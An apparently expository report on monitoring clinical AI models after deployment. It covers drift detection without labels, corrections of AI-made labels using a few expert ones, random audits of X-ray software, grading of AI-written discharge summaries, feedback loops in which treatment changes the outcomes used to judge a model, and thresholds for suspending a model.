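A model's own probabilities can give a rough estimate of its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives every flagged patient a 30% risk, its positive predictive value should be about 30%. Solozobov describes open-source monitoring software that works this way. The estimate depends on calibration, though, which often fails. If a new treatment halved the true risk to 15%, the software would still report 30%.

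Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error from the inputs. This can be easier than the original task. In one experiment, a network trained on photographs of celebrities did badly on men with blond hair, so the second model mainly had to learn to recognise photographs of such men.

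The predicted errors are crude, so the method uses them only to sort cases. The researchers choose two cut-offs using older cases with known outcomes. A case counts as high-error if its true error is above the first cut-off, and the software flags it if its predicted error is above the second. They choose the pair that catches the most high-error cases while keeping low-error cases below 20% of those flagged. After launch, the software tracks the share of cases it flags and uses statistical bounds from Podkopaev and Ramdas to raise an alarm when that share has risen too far.

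Suppose the software flagged 100 of 1,000 older cases, of which 80 were high-error and 20 were not. It now flags 200 of every 1,000. Without the allowance for chance, the method subtracts the same 20 from the 200, which gives at least 180 high-error cases per 1,000.

This is correct only if low-error cases are no more likely to be flagged than they were before. If a new clinic sends patients who look unusual but whom the model handles well, the extra flags may all be for low-error cases, making the alarm false. The method can also miss real harm because the second model uses only the inputs. If a treatment changes the outcomes of otherwise similar patients, the share of flagged cases stays the same.

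Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on thousands of artificial changes to four datasets on house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health. They counted a change as harmful if the same test detected it when given the true errors. The method caught 83% of the harmful changes, and 11% of its alarms were false. Tracking the average predicted error instead caught 67%, with 41% of alarms false. The second models explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in error, so the sorting step made a considerable difference.

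The method did worse on real changes. The researchers trained an income model for each US state on data from 2014 and ran it on data from other states and later years. Only about 2% of the alarms were false, but the method missed more than half of the harmful changes. Any rise in error counted as harmful, so some of the missed changes may have been too small to matter. Still, a hospital using this method shouldn't take a lack of alarms as proof that its model is safe.

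It isn't clear how well the method would work on medical images. Badea and colleagues tried a simplified version on chest X-rays, but their second models explained only 6% and 8% of the variation in error, which they considered too little for a fair test.

### Correcting AI labels with a few expert ones

The assumption about low-error cases becomes unnecessary if experts keep labelling a small share of cases. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, have another AI model label every case and use the expert labels to work out how far the AI labels are off:

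estimated error rate = error rate from AI labels on the unchecked cases + (error rate from expert labels − error rate from AI labels, both on the checked cases)

For example, suppose the AI labels put a model's error rate at 8% across 1,500 unchecked cases. Experts check another 100 cases and find 12 errors, while the AI labels for the same 100 cases show nine. The AI labels understate the error rate there by three percentage points, so adding three points to the 8% gives a corrected estimate of 11%.

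The corrected estimate is right on average even if the AI labels are bad. But bad labels make it noisier, so the alarm can come later than it would with expert labels alone. The software can limit this by giving the AI labels less weight when they have recently matched the experts' labels poorly.

The method fails if the checked cases differ from the rest. If radiologists label only the films that a colleague has queried, a correction based on those difficult films won't suit the ordinary ones. The method also needs a steady supply of expert labels. If they arrive three months late, the estimate describes the model as it was three months ago.

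The gain in speed was modest. In one experiment, a network classified small photographs while the researchers gradually added noise, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled pictures at each step. The error rate passed the permitted level at step 600. The method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for a test that used only the labelled pictures, so the method shortened the delay by about a fifth. A method without any labels raised no alarm during the experiment. Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a monitor with the more usual 5% limit would take longer.

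### Agreement among several models

The methods described so far estimate how well a model does across many cases, but a radiologist reading a scan needs to know whether to trust the software on that scan. In *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built at Stanford for this purpose. According to Carey, in *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model*, they applied it to an FDA-cleared product for detecting bleeding in the brain.

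The monitoring system runs five additional models, each with a different design, on the same scan as the product and reports the percentage that agree with the product. If all five agree, the radiologist can be more confident in the result. If few do, the radiologist can take a closer look or ask a colleague. The system doesn't need access to the product's internal workings, which manufacturers usually keep secret.

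The researchers tested the system on nearly 3,000 imaging studies and weighed the errors its warnings could correct against the false warnings. When the product reported a bleed, the warnings were worthwhile regardless of how common bleeds were. When it reported no bleed, the warnings helped a little if bleeds were common. But if bleeds were rare, nearly all of the product's negative results were correct, and the false warnings often outweighed the benefit. A hospital might therefore show warnings only for positive results.

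Four or five additional models worked best, and the benefit of more training data levelled off at about a quarter of the full dataset. But the models need labelled scans for every new task, and the system's performance varied with patients' sex, age and race. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* suggests that the system could also detect drift caused by new scanners, but does not report a test of this.

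Several models can agree and all be wrong. Suppose the product and five other models each miss ten of every 100 bleeds. If their misses were unrelated, the chance that all five would also miss a bleed the product had missed would be 1 in 100,000. But if five of the product's ten misses are bleeds too faint for any of the models to detect, half of its misses will come with 100% agreement. Fang and colleagues found that their system tended to fail on very subtle bleeds and on features that closely resemble bleeding, which are also hard for radiologists.

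Comparing AI models with each other cannot replace comparison with a non-AI baseline, because models that learned from similar scans are likely to have similar weaknesses. A new scanner could also make all of them worse at once. To find shared errors, a hospital needs evidence from outside the models, such as a radiologist's own reading, a later scan or what happened to the patient.

### Random audits

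Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists report a random sample of the chest X-rays that software classifies as normal. They doubt that reports of harm would be enough, since people seldom report problems with medical devices. A random audit can also uncover mistakes that nobody suspects.

Misses are hard to measure because they should be rare. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which software tuned for this task had a sensitivity above 99% and a specificity of 28% to 67%. If 200 of every 1,000 films are abnormal, software with 99% sensitivity and 50% specificity labels 402 films normal. Two of those are misses, a miss rate of 0.5% among the films that no radiologist reads.

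If the miss rate is p, the chance of finding no misses in n randomly chosen films is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this has to be 5% or less, so n must be at least log 0.05 / log(1 − p), or roughly 3/p.

| Miss rate among films called normal | Films to audit for a 95% chance of finding a miss | Time needed at 50 audits a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 6 months |
| 0.5% | 598 | 1 year |
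| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5 years |

By the same calculation, if a hospital's radiologists audit 300 films and find no misses, the miss rate is probably below 1%, but it could still be several times higher than 0.1%.

One miss doesn't show that the software has become worse, because even good software misses something eventually. A hospital has to audit about 900 films to have about an 80% chance of noticing that the miss rate has doubled from 1% to 2%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

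These figures assume the auditing radiologist never misses anything. If radiologists catch only 80% of the software's misses, the hospital needs about 375 films instead of 299 at a miss rate of 1%. They may also read less carefully if they know the software has already called a film normal, so it is better to mix the audit films, unmarked, into their ordinary work. This also helps radiologists keep their sense of what normal looks like. Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who see only abnormal films will lose that sense and that trainees will never acquire it, so they suggest giving radiologists a random share of the normal films.

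An audit sample also has to reflect the current mix of patients. Kore and colleagues give an example that works roughly as follows. A hospital audits 90 men and ten women every month because 90% of its patients are men. The model is wrong for 10% of men and 20% of women, so the audit finds an error rate of 11%. If women later make up 90% of patients, the true error rate rises to 19%, but an audit with the old quotas will still find 11%. Choosing films at random from all current patients avoids the problem.

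An audit by radiologists measures how often they disagree with the software, but doesn't establish who is right. Nash and colleagues propose that autonomous software should do at least as well as the professional standards for people who report chest X-rays. To test that, a hospital needs both the software's and a person's readings of the same X-rays, and better evidence of the right answer where they differ, such as a CT scan or a cancer diagnosis in the following year.

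### Choosing which cases to audit

A hospital could learn more from the same number of audits by choosing films that are more likely to contain a miss. Suppose the software calls 1,000 films normal in a month, and other models' results differ from the software's on 100 of them. The hospital audits all 100 and finds ten misses. It also audits 45 of the other 900, chosen at random, and finds one. Dividing 11 misses by 145 films would give a miss rate of 7.6%, which is far too high. Each randomly chosen film represents 20 films, so the one miss among them counts as 20. The estimate is then 30 misses in 1,000 films, or 3%. This estimate is still very uncertain because 20 of the 30 misses come from a single film. Without the random sample, though, the hospital would have no estimate for those 900 films.

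Cao studies when to buy labels to detect a rise in errors quickly. If a monitor checks one case in 100 and the model gets worse just after a check, 99 more cases go by before the next one. Cao proves that no rule can avoid this kind of wait if it decides when to check using only the results of past checks. When the harmful change also alters the inputs, which the monitor can observe without buying labels, the monitor can detect that change and start checking every case straight away.

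Suppose the highest acceptable error rate is 20% and the true rate rises to 30%. With a false-alarm threshold of 1,000, even a monitor that checks every case needs about 245 cases to detect the rise. A monitor that normally checks 1% of cases and relies only on past results needs at least about 100 more in the worst case. Using the inputs to decide when to check can avoid those extra cases. Cao proved this for a simplified statistical model and found the same pattern in experiments with census data.

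In this scheme, a change in the inputs can only prompt more checks. The alarm depends on the errors those checks find, so a harmless change can't justify an alarm by itself. But in Cao's experiments, harmless changes still led the monitor to request almost every label, because the label budget applied only to the original conditions. A hospital with two radiologists to spare for audits would need a firm upper limit on checks. It would also have to keep making some checks when the inputs look normal, because outcomes can change even when the inputs don't.

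### Text with no single right answer

Two doctors can write different discharge summaries for the same patient, and both can be good. Because there is no single correct summary to compare an AI-generated one with, the hospital has to decide what counts as an error. The summaries can also change without the hospital altering anything, because the supplier may change the underlying language model.

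A fixed test set can detect this second problem. The hospital could keep 200 old patient records, list the facts that each summary must contain, such as new medicines and pending test results, and run the set every week. Since the records stay the same, a lasting change in the results points to a change in the system. A language model can write different summaries of the same record, so the hospital first needs several runs to learn how much the results normally vary. The test can't show how the system handles a new drug or a new style of note, because the old records contain neither.

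Clinicians can grade a sample of summaries for current patients. An evaluation of AI-generated discharge summaries at Duke covered 13,491 hospitalizations and found average grades above 4.75 out of 5. These grades suggest that most summaries were good, but a high average can hide rare, serious errors. The average would be 4.75 even if one summary in 16 scored 1 and the rest scored 5. If one summary in 1,000 contained a dangerous mistake, about 13 of the 13,491 hospitalizations would be affected, but giving those summaries a 1 instead of a 5 would lower the average by only 0.004.

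Grades also depend on what the grader reads. Someone who sees only the summary can tell that a sentence is unclear, but not that the summary leaves out a blood thinner the patient started taking last week. To find omissions, the grader has to check the patient's record, which takes much longer. The hospital should therefore count serious errors and omissions separately from grades for style and clarity. For a 95% chance of finding an error that occurs in one summary in 1,000, clinicians would have to check about 3,000 randomly chosen summaries against the records.

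An AI grader can read every summary, but it makes errors too, and may overlook the same omission as the model that wrote the summary. Zhang and colleagues tested AI-made labels on a small language model that answered questions from medical exams and other sources. The model's error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm came sooner with stronger labelling models, at about step 509 with the weakest and step 450 with the strongest. The researchers could correct the AI labels because these questions had known answers. Correcting labels for summaries would require clinicians' judgements.

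Suppose an AI grader passes 96% of 2,000 summaries. Clinicians check another 100 against the records and pass 88, while the AI grader passes 95 of the same 100. The AI grader's pass rate on those 100 is 7 points higher than the clinicians', so the corrected pass rate for the 2,000 is 89%. If the clinicians and the AI grader disagreed on nine of the 100, the 95% interval is plus or minus about 5.8 points. The clinicians' checks alone would have given 88%, plus or minus about 6.4 points, so the AI grading adds very little precision. It would add more if the AI grader disagreed with the clinicians less often.

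An AI grader can also change when its supplier updates it. A fall in grades may then mean that the summaries are worse or that the grader has become stricter. The hospital can check by having the grader regularly grade a fixed set of old summaries that clinicians have already graded, since a change in those grades would show that the grader has changed.

These grades don't show whether the AI-generated summaries are better than the ones doctors would have written, which may also contain mistakes. To compare them, the hospital needs both versions for the same patients, and reviewers who check each version against the record without knowing which one the AI wrote. The discordant cases are the patients for whom only one version contains a serious error. The comparison is easiest in shadow mode, while doctors still write every summary themselves. Once doctors start from an AI draft, the hospital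 loses this baseline unless it asks them to write a small random sample of summaries without seeing the draft.

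## What if acting on the model changes the outcomes used to judge it?

Nurses who respond to a deterioration alert may change what happens to the patient. If the patient then stays well, the alert may have been false, or it may have led to care that saved the patient's life. This problem doesn't arise when a radiologist audits an X-ray, because the audit doesn't change what is on it.

Suppose the model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and all 100 would deteriorate without extra treatment. Nurses respond to every alert, and the treatment prevents 60 of the deteriorations. The hospital's records then show 100 alerts followed by 40 deteriorations, so the positive predictive value appears to be 40% when it was 100%. Sensitivity also appears lower than it was. If another 20 patients deteriorated without an alert, the model flagged 100 of the 120 patients who would have deteriorated without extra treatment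 (83%), but the records show alerts for only 40 of the 60 who did deteriorate (67%).

A better treatment would make the model look even worse. Feng and colleagues, in their paper on control charts, point out that the more effective a model is, the faster it will appear to degrade. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, show how large this effect can be, using a simulation they first presented in 2025. They took a published model of ward deterioration with an AUROC of 0.86 and simulated treatments for flagged patients who had received none, turning some bad outcomes into good ones. As treatment became more common and more effective, the AUROC fell as low as 0.24, although the model's predictions had not changed. At that extreme, treatment saves nearly every flagged patient, so those who still deteriorate mostly have low scores. Real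 treatments don't work that well, but a much smaller effect could still set off an alarm.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) suggests that results like Michigan's for Epic's sepsis model may partly reflect this effect. But the effect probably can't explain most of the model's poor sensitivity there. The model caught 843 sepsis cases and missed 1,709. For its true sensitivity to have been two-thirds, the alerts would have had to prevent about 2,600 additional cases, more than the hospital recorded in total.

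### Retraining on changed outcomes

A hospital that believes the 40% figure may retrain the model. The new model would learn that patients like the 100 flagged earlier have a 40% risk. If the hospital sends alerts only above 50%, nurses would no longer hear about these patients, and all 100 would deteriorate. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) describes the same failure in sepsis, where a retrained model can learn to associate signs of high risk with good outcomes.

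In 2023, Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this problem using 130,000 intensive care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days. According to I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining. In a second scenario, a kidney injury model was already in use when they trained a new mortality model, which lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When both models ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

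Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains how using one model can make another less reliable. If a model helps doctors prevent sepsis and some of the deaths it would have caused, a mortality model trained on the later records learns a distorted link between patients' condition and their risk of dying. When two models run at the same time, acting on one model's prediction can make the other's out of date.

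The size of these simulated losses depends on assumptions about how doctors respond and how well treatment works, so they don't predict what any particular hospital would see. Vaid and colleagues recommended that developers simulate their retraining plans at each hospital beforehand. They also wanted hospitals to record when and how predictions influenced care, because most proposed remedies depend on that information.

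Ansari and colleagues warn that adding treatment to the model's inputs can make the problem worse. Doctors tend to treat sicker patients, so the model may learn to associate treatment with danger and give treated patients even higher risks. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) instead describes models that estimate a patient's risk under each possible treatment. Ideally, developers would train these models on data from randomised trials, but such data are often unavailable. If they use ordinary records, they have to assume that the records include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

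### Predictions that make themselves true

A prediction can also lead doctors to withhold care, which makes a bad outcome more likely. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and treats only patients with slow-growing tumours because they have the best outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who would benefit most.

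Monitoring could miss the harm. Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing tumours. When all of them received radiotherapy, 60 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 with fast-growing tumours survived for six months. Under the new policy, 60 with slow-growing tumours still survive that long, but only 20 with fast-growing tumours do. Twenty more patients have died, yet the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the difference between the groups is larger.

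Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what a change in AUROC means in a simple setting. Patients fall into two groups. The hospital used to treat either everyone or no one, and it now treats only the group the model selects.

| Whom the hospital treats now | Whom it treated before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | No one | Harm | Benefit |
| High-risk patients | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
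| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the last row of the table. A deterioration alert that introduces a new treatment belongs in the first row, where a falling AUROC is a good sign. The table applies only if nothing else has changed, because a broken laboratory feed would also lower the AUROC. The analysis doesn't cover the situation on most wards, where staff were already treating some of the patients before the alert was introduced.

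Calibration would reveal a change in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survive. But calibration would also worsen if treatment had saved patients, so staff would still have to find out whether the change had harmed or helped them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after launch has made no difference to outcomes, either because doctors treat the same patients as before or because the change in treatment has no effect. If a model that is supposed to prevent deaths stays perfectly calibrated after launch, that is a reason to check whether anyone is acting on it.

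Retraining can make this kind of harm permanent. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that helps decide who receives ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The model estimates a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, and the hospital offers ECMO only at 10% or above. Such patients die without ECMO, and the retrained model estimates their chance of survival at 0%. If ECMO later improved enough to save them, the hospital's data would not show it.

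An alert can also look right because staff reacted to it, as may have happened with the rapid response calls in the Vanderbilt study of the Epic index. Transfers to intensive care can be affected in the same way. Deaths and cardiac arrests depend less on staff decisions, but they are rarer, so a monitor that used only these would take longer to raise an alarm.

### Judging only untreated patients

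One remedy is to evaluate the model only on untreated patients, whose outcomes treatment could not have changed. These patients mostly have low predicted risks, so the model's overall accuracy or AUROC among them doesn't represent its performance across the whole ward. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, instead check the model's calibration among untreated patients.

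Checking predictions against outcomes in untreated patients works if, among patients with the same prediction, staff's choice of whom to treat is unrelated to how the patients would do without treatment. Nurses often break this condition by choosing patients who look pale or confused. The method can still detect a change if the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose nurses pick out the sickest patients so consistently that only 20% of the untreated patients with a 30% prediction deteriorate. If that figure later rises to 30% and the bias hasn't changed, the true risk has risen by ten percentage points, even though the prediction now appears accurate.

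The bias may change over time, because staff's trust in a model changes with experience. In one of the paper's simulations, doctors began to rely more on their own information just as the model got worse. The chance of detecting the decline dropped by 30%, though the researchers consider such exact timing unlikely. Too much trust can also delay detection. When doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, and the risk had changed most for those patients, the alarm came much later because hardly any of them remained in the data.

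The researchers also tested the method on past records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco, monitoring a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. Monitoring started in December 2019, the chart began to rise in May 2020, and the alarm came late that year. The hospital had changed its use of anti-nausea drugs, and the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery. In a second run, retraining the model every ten observations raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.63, and the chart showed no change in calibration. Retraining worked here, but the model had never guided treatment, so its predictions could not have distorted the data.

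### Weighting by the chance of treatment

A hospital can also use untreated patients to represent similar treated patients. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, and 50 of them look very ill. Nurses treat 45 of those 50 and 25 of the other 50. Of the untreated patients, four of the five who looked very ill deteriorate, as do ten of the 25 who did not. Counting each untreated patient once gives a positive predictive value of 14 out of 30, or 47%. But each untreated patient who looked very ill represents ten patients, and each of the others represents two. Weighting them accordingly gives 40 + 20 = 60 deteriorations among the 100 flagged patients, or 60%.

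The calculation requires a record of everything that affected both treatment and outcome, including how ill the patients looked. Every kind of patient must also have some chance of going untreated. If nurses had treated all 50 who looked very ill, there would be no untreated patients to represent that group. Such gaps become more likely as a model becomes more accurate and staff follow it more closely.

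Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compared several monitoring methods in a simulation of a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors could respond to a prediction by booking a follow-up appointment. A simple monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest to raise an alarm when the risk rose for all patients, because treatment had already lowered the apparent positive predictive value, but it was among the slowest in some other cases.

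The most sensitive of the methods that accounted for treatment looked for groups of patients whose predictions were too extreme, such as a 90% prediction for patients whose true risk was 70%. It doesn't use weights, so a hospital can start without first studying how staff choose whom to treat. It still assumes that the records contain everything relevant to that choice. It can also raise an alarm over a small group for whom the model was never well calibrated, so the model may need recalibrating before monitoring starts.

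Randomising the treatment removed the need for that assumption but didn't always speed up detection. It helped when the change affected patients who had a follow-up appointment, which was the less common choice in ordinary practice. Randomising slowed detection when the change affected patients without one, because ordinary records already included more of them.

### Estimating what treatment prevented

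Ansari and colleagues propose adding the prevented cases back. In the example with 100 alerts and 40 recorded deteriorations, suppose treatment prevented ten deteriorations per 1,000 patients before launch and now prevents 70. The model led to the extra 60 prevented cases, or 0.6 per alert. Adding 60 percentage points to the observed 40% gives the true positive predictive value of 100%.

The hospital can't observe the 60, so it has to estimate them from how many patients receive treatment and how well the treatment works. An estimate of 45 would give a corrected value of 85% and might lead the hospital to search for a fault that doesn't exist. An overestimate could hide a real decline. But some errors cancel out if they were the same before and after launch. For example, when intensive care is always full, a model can change who gets a bed but not how many patients do, so a constant error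 in the estimated benefit has little effect on the result.

In a simulation with a million patients and 100 clinicians, the corrected figures closely followed the true ones. But the simulated clinicians, unlike real nurses, never acted on information unavailable to the model. The method also handles only one yes-or-no prediction per patient, while many deterioration scores update throughout the day.

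If the model affects care only through its alerts, patients without an alert receive the same care as they would have without the model, so the negative predictive value (the share of these patients who stay well) needs no correction. In the example, it is 880 of 900 whether or not nurses act on the alerts. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues found that this measure can look too good, but they were estimating what would happen under a particular treatment, and doctors also treat some patients who have no alert. A hospital therefore has to decide whether to estimate what would happen without the model or without the treatment.

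Comparing patients just above and just below the alert threshold, as Gallo and colleagues did at Stanford, can estimate what the alerts prevent. This assumes that nothing else changes at the threshold. If nurses can see the scores, they may also respond to patients just below the threshold, which makes the alert's effect look smaller.

### Withholding a few alerts at random

The most direct solution is to hide a small random share of alerts from staff and track what happens to those patients. Feng and colleagues consider this the best approach statistically, because only chance determines whose alerts are hidden. It also shows whether the alerts help. If 30% of patients with hidden alerts deteriorate, compared with 12% of those whose alerts reach the nurses, the model is still identifying patients at risk and the nurses' response is working.

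On the invented wards, the model raises 100 alerts a month, and 30 of those patients would deteriorate if staff did not respond. The hospital would need to hide about 80 alerts to measure the positive predictive value to within ten percentage points, which would take 16 months if it hid one alert in 20. About 24 of the 80 patients would deteriorate. If responding to an alert prevents 60% of deteriorations, showing the alerts would have spared about 14 of them. Hiding one alert in five would shorten the study to four months with the same expected harm, because the hospital would still hide 80 alerts.

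The strongest argument for withholding some alerts is that the hospital may otherwise be unable to tell a successful model from a broken one. It could switch off alerts that save lives, or keep useless ones for years that take nurses away from other patients. Either mistake could harm far more than 14 people. Patients whose alerts are hidden still receive the care that everyone had before launch.

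The objection to withholding alerts is that the hospital deliberately keeps a warning about a particular patient from the people who could help. That patient takes on a risk mainly for the benefit of others, perhaps without knowing it. Ansari and colleagues argue that once alerts have become standard care, withholding them may put patients at risk or unfairly reduce the care they receive. They describe the practice as a randomised trial that never ends or keeps recurring. Feng and colleagues add that hospital quality programmes usually consider only small departures from standard care.

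Withholding alerts, like using a control group, is easiest to defend while their benefit is uncertain. A hospital can reduce the risk by hiding only alerts just above the threshold and leaving NEWS visible, so that very ill patients still get a response. Both precautions limit what the hospital can learn, because patients near the threshold may not resemble sicker ones and responses to NEWS also change outcomes. The hospital should simulate the plan first, because it has little reason to put patients at risk if hiding alerts would not help it detect a decline in the model's performance sooner.

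### Watching the steps between alert and outcome

Even without hiding alerts, a hospital can get some evidence of why outcomes changed by recording whether staff responded to each alert, what treatment they gave and how soon. If fewer flagged patients are deteriorating and nurses are treating more of them than before, the model may be a success. If treatment hasn't changed, the model's predictions may have become worse, although the treatment could also have become more effective. For this reason, Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how consistently clinicians follow a model's advice.

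Checking a model against earlier outcomes can also help. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model built to predict 30-day survival could be checked against survival at five days. This gives a faster warning and leaves less time for treatment to alter the result, but treatment can still save someone within five days. Software may eventually help to tell whether the model's own influence or something external has changed the data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on predictions that alter outcomes, lists a method for doing this.

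Tracking deaths or length of stay across the hospital can show that a benefit has faded, even if the model is still accurate. Such trends can't establish the cause, so Fosset and colleagues treat them as a warning that can justify a formal study. Van Amsterdam and colleagues think the best test is a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model.

### Why a points score has the same problem

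Calculating NEWS in the background doesn't solve the problem, because the hospital judges both methods by the same altered outcomes. The earlier paired table had 200 patients who would deteriorate. Both methods flagged 110 of them, the model alone flagged 40, NEWS alone flagged 20, and neither flagged 30. If responding to an alert prevents deterioration in 60% of these patients, how well each method appears to perform depends on which alerts the nurses see.

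| Nurses respond to | Recorded cases that only the model flagged | Recorded cases that only NEWS flagged | Model's apparent sensitivity | NEWS's apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 | 20 | 75% | 65% |
| Model only | 16 | 20 | 55% | 58% |
| NEWS only | 40 | 8 | 69% | 43% |
| Both | 16 | 8 | 61% | 53% |

When nurses respond only to the model, treatment prevents many of the deteriorations that the model alone predicted, so NEWS appears to be better. For example, if the model alone flagged 40 patients who would deteriorate without treatment, NEWS alone flagged 20, and the response to the model prevented 80% of the 40 deteriorations, then 20 of the 28 remaining discordant cases (71%) would favor NEWS. The e-process with multipliers of 1.4 and 0.6 would then usually raise an alarm after about 30 to 40 discordant cases, even though the model found twice as many patients missed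 by NEWS as NEWS found missed by the model.

Shadow mode has the opposite bias if nurses are already using NEWS. They prevent some of the deteriorations that NEWS flags, so the model's lead appears to be 26 points instead of ten. A hospital could approve a model on this evidence and then find that its advantage disappears after launch, when the bias reverses.

If nurses respond to alerts from both methods, the discordant cases stay in the correct ratio of two to one, provided that nurses respond to each method equally often and treatment works equally well for both groups. Nurses also have more alerts to answer, so a hospital might do this only for a limited comparison period. Hiding the model's alerts at random doesn't make the comparison fair if nurses still respond to NEWS, because patients whose alerts are hidden are then treated as they would be in shadow mode.

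The bias also reverses when a prediction leads doctors to withhold effective care, because the resulting deaths make the method that made the prediction look more accurate. This can happen with scores that don't use AI. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which doctors use to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. If a hospital compared a new model with a score that had guided treatment like this, the score could look better partly because doctors had acted on it.

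## When should an alarm stop the system, and who decides?

If the model starts to do worse than NEWS in a hospital's records, it may be failing, or nurses may be acting on its alerts and preventing the deteriorations it predicted. Switching it off would protect patients in the first case but harm them in the second, so the hospital needs several possible responses to an alarm and has to decide in advance who chooses between them.

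### Four responses

The mildest response is to investigate while the model keeps running. The hospital can also restrict the model, for example by turning it off for one ward or for images from one scanner. If the hospital suspends the model, staff return to the fallback and the model may be restored later, whereas withdrawal is permanent.

Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026), in *High Time for Pathology AI*, propose that laboratories set warning and stop thresholds before launch. Crossing one could lead to an investigation, a referral to someone more senior, a supervised update or, if safety is at risk, a temporary suspension. They have not formally validated this framework, and they leave each laboratory to choose its own threshold values.

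Restricting a system's use makes sense when a fault affects only some patients, such as those examined with one generation of equipment. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends that institutions specify before launch when staff should not use a system. The software should enforce such limits where it can, because a busy nurse may not remember which patients' scores to ignore.

### Which signals can stop a model automatically?

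Some faults are obvious without statistics. If a model outputs a risk of 140%, or gives every patient the same score, software can suspend its alerts within seconds. Software can also suspend them when an essential input disappears, but the rule must allow for the missing data that are normal on a ward. One patient without a recent blood test is no cause for concern, but if a whole hospital has had no new blood results for four hours, the laboratory feed is probably broken.

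A sudden jump in alerts is harder to interpret because many of the extra alerts may be correct, as in the 2020 surge in sepsis alerts. The limit for an automatic stop should therefore be high, such as three times the usual number of alerts in a day, and a person should review smaller jumps. That person can compare the model's alerts with NEWS alerts. If the model's alerts have tripled and NEWS alerts have not changed, a fault is likely, but if both have risen, the patients are probably sicker.

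At least one certified product already stops automatically. In September 2026 Vara, a Berlin company, announced European certification for software that can report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. A monitoring system tracks changes in the mammography equipment, the health of the software and daily performance signals. If these move outside set limits, the site goes back to having radiologists read every mammogram. The announcement gives no figures for how often this happens or how often it is unnecessary. Stopping also requires enough radiologists to take over the reading. If the software had been clearing half of a site's mammograms, the site's radiologists would suddenly have at least twice as many to read.

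A slow decline leaves time to look for the cause, and there are many possible causes, including the model's own success. Harm in one subgroup also needs judgement, because stopping the model for everyone takes it away from patients it still helps. Stopping may not help even the affected subgroup. If the model's sensitivity in patients over 80 has fallen from 60% to 50%, but NEWS detects only 45% of deteriorations in the same patients, switching to NEWS would mean missing more deteriorations.

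### How sure does the hospital need to be?

The hospital rarely knows whether a model is faulty when it has to decide. Suppose that a faulty model would miss three more deteriorations a week than NEWS, and a sound one would miss one fewer. If the probability of a fault is p, keeping the model for another week adds an average of 3p missed deteriorations and prevents 1 − p. Stopping is better when

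3p > 1 − p, or p > 1 / (1 + 3) = 25%

The hospital should therefore suspend this model even if it is 70% likely to be sound. More generally, if a faulty model causes H extra misses and a sound one prevents G, stopping is better once the probability p that the model is faulty exceeds G / (G + H).

This assumes that nurses will use NEWS as well after the stop as the hospital's comparison assumed. Nurses who have relied on the model for years may be slow to act on a NEWS score. Each extra deterioration they miss weakens the case for stopping.

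| Extra deteriorations missed each week because the fallback works poorly | Misses a faulty model adds, compared with the fallback | Misses a sound model prevents, compared with the fallback | Stop if the probability of a fault is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | Never better to stop |

In the last row, even a model known to be faulty does no worse than the fallback. A hospital that keeps its staff practised in NEWS can justify stopping the model on much weaker evidence.

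Changing methods can also cause harm. If the confusion from each change leads to one missed deterioration, and an investigation takes a week, suspending the model during the investigation is worthwhile only if the probability of a fault is above 50%. For a four-week investigation the threshold is 31%, because the hospital would otherwise run a possibly faulty model for longer. If checking for a fault takes an afternoon, it may make sense to check before stopping the model.

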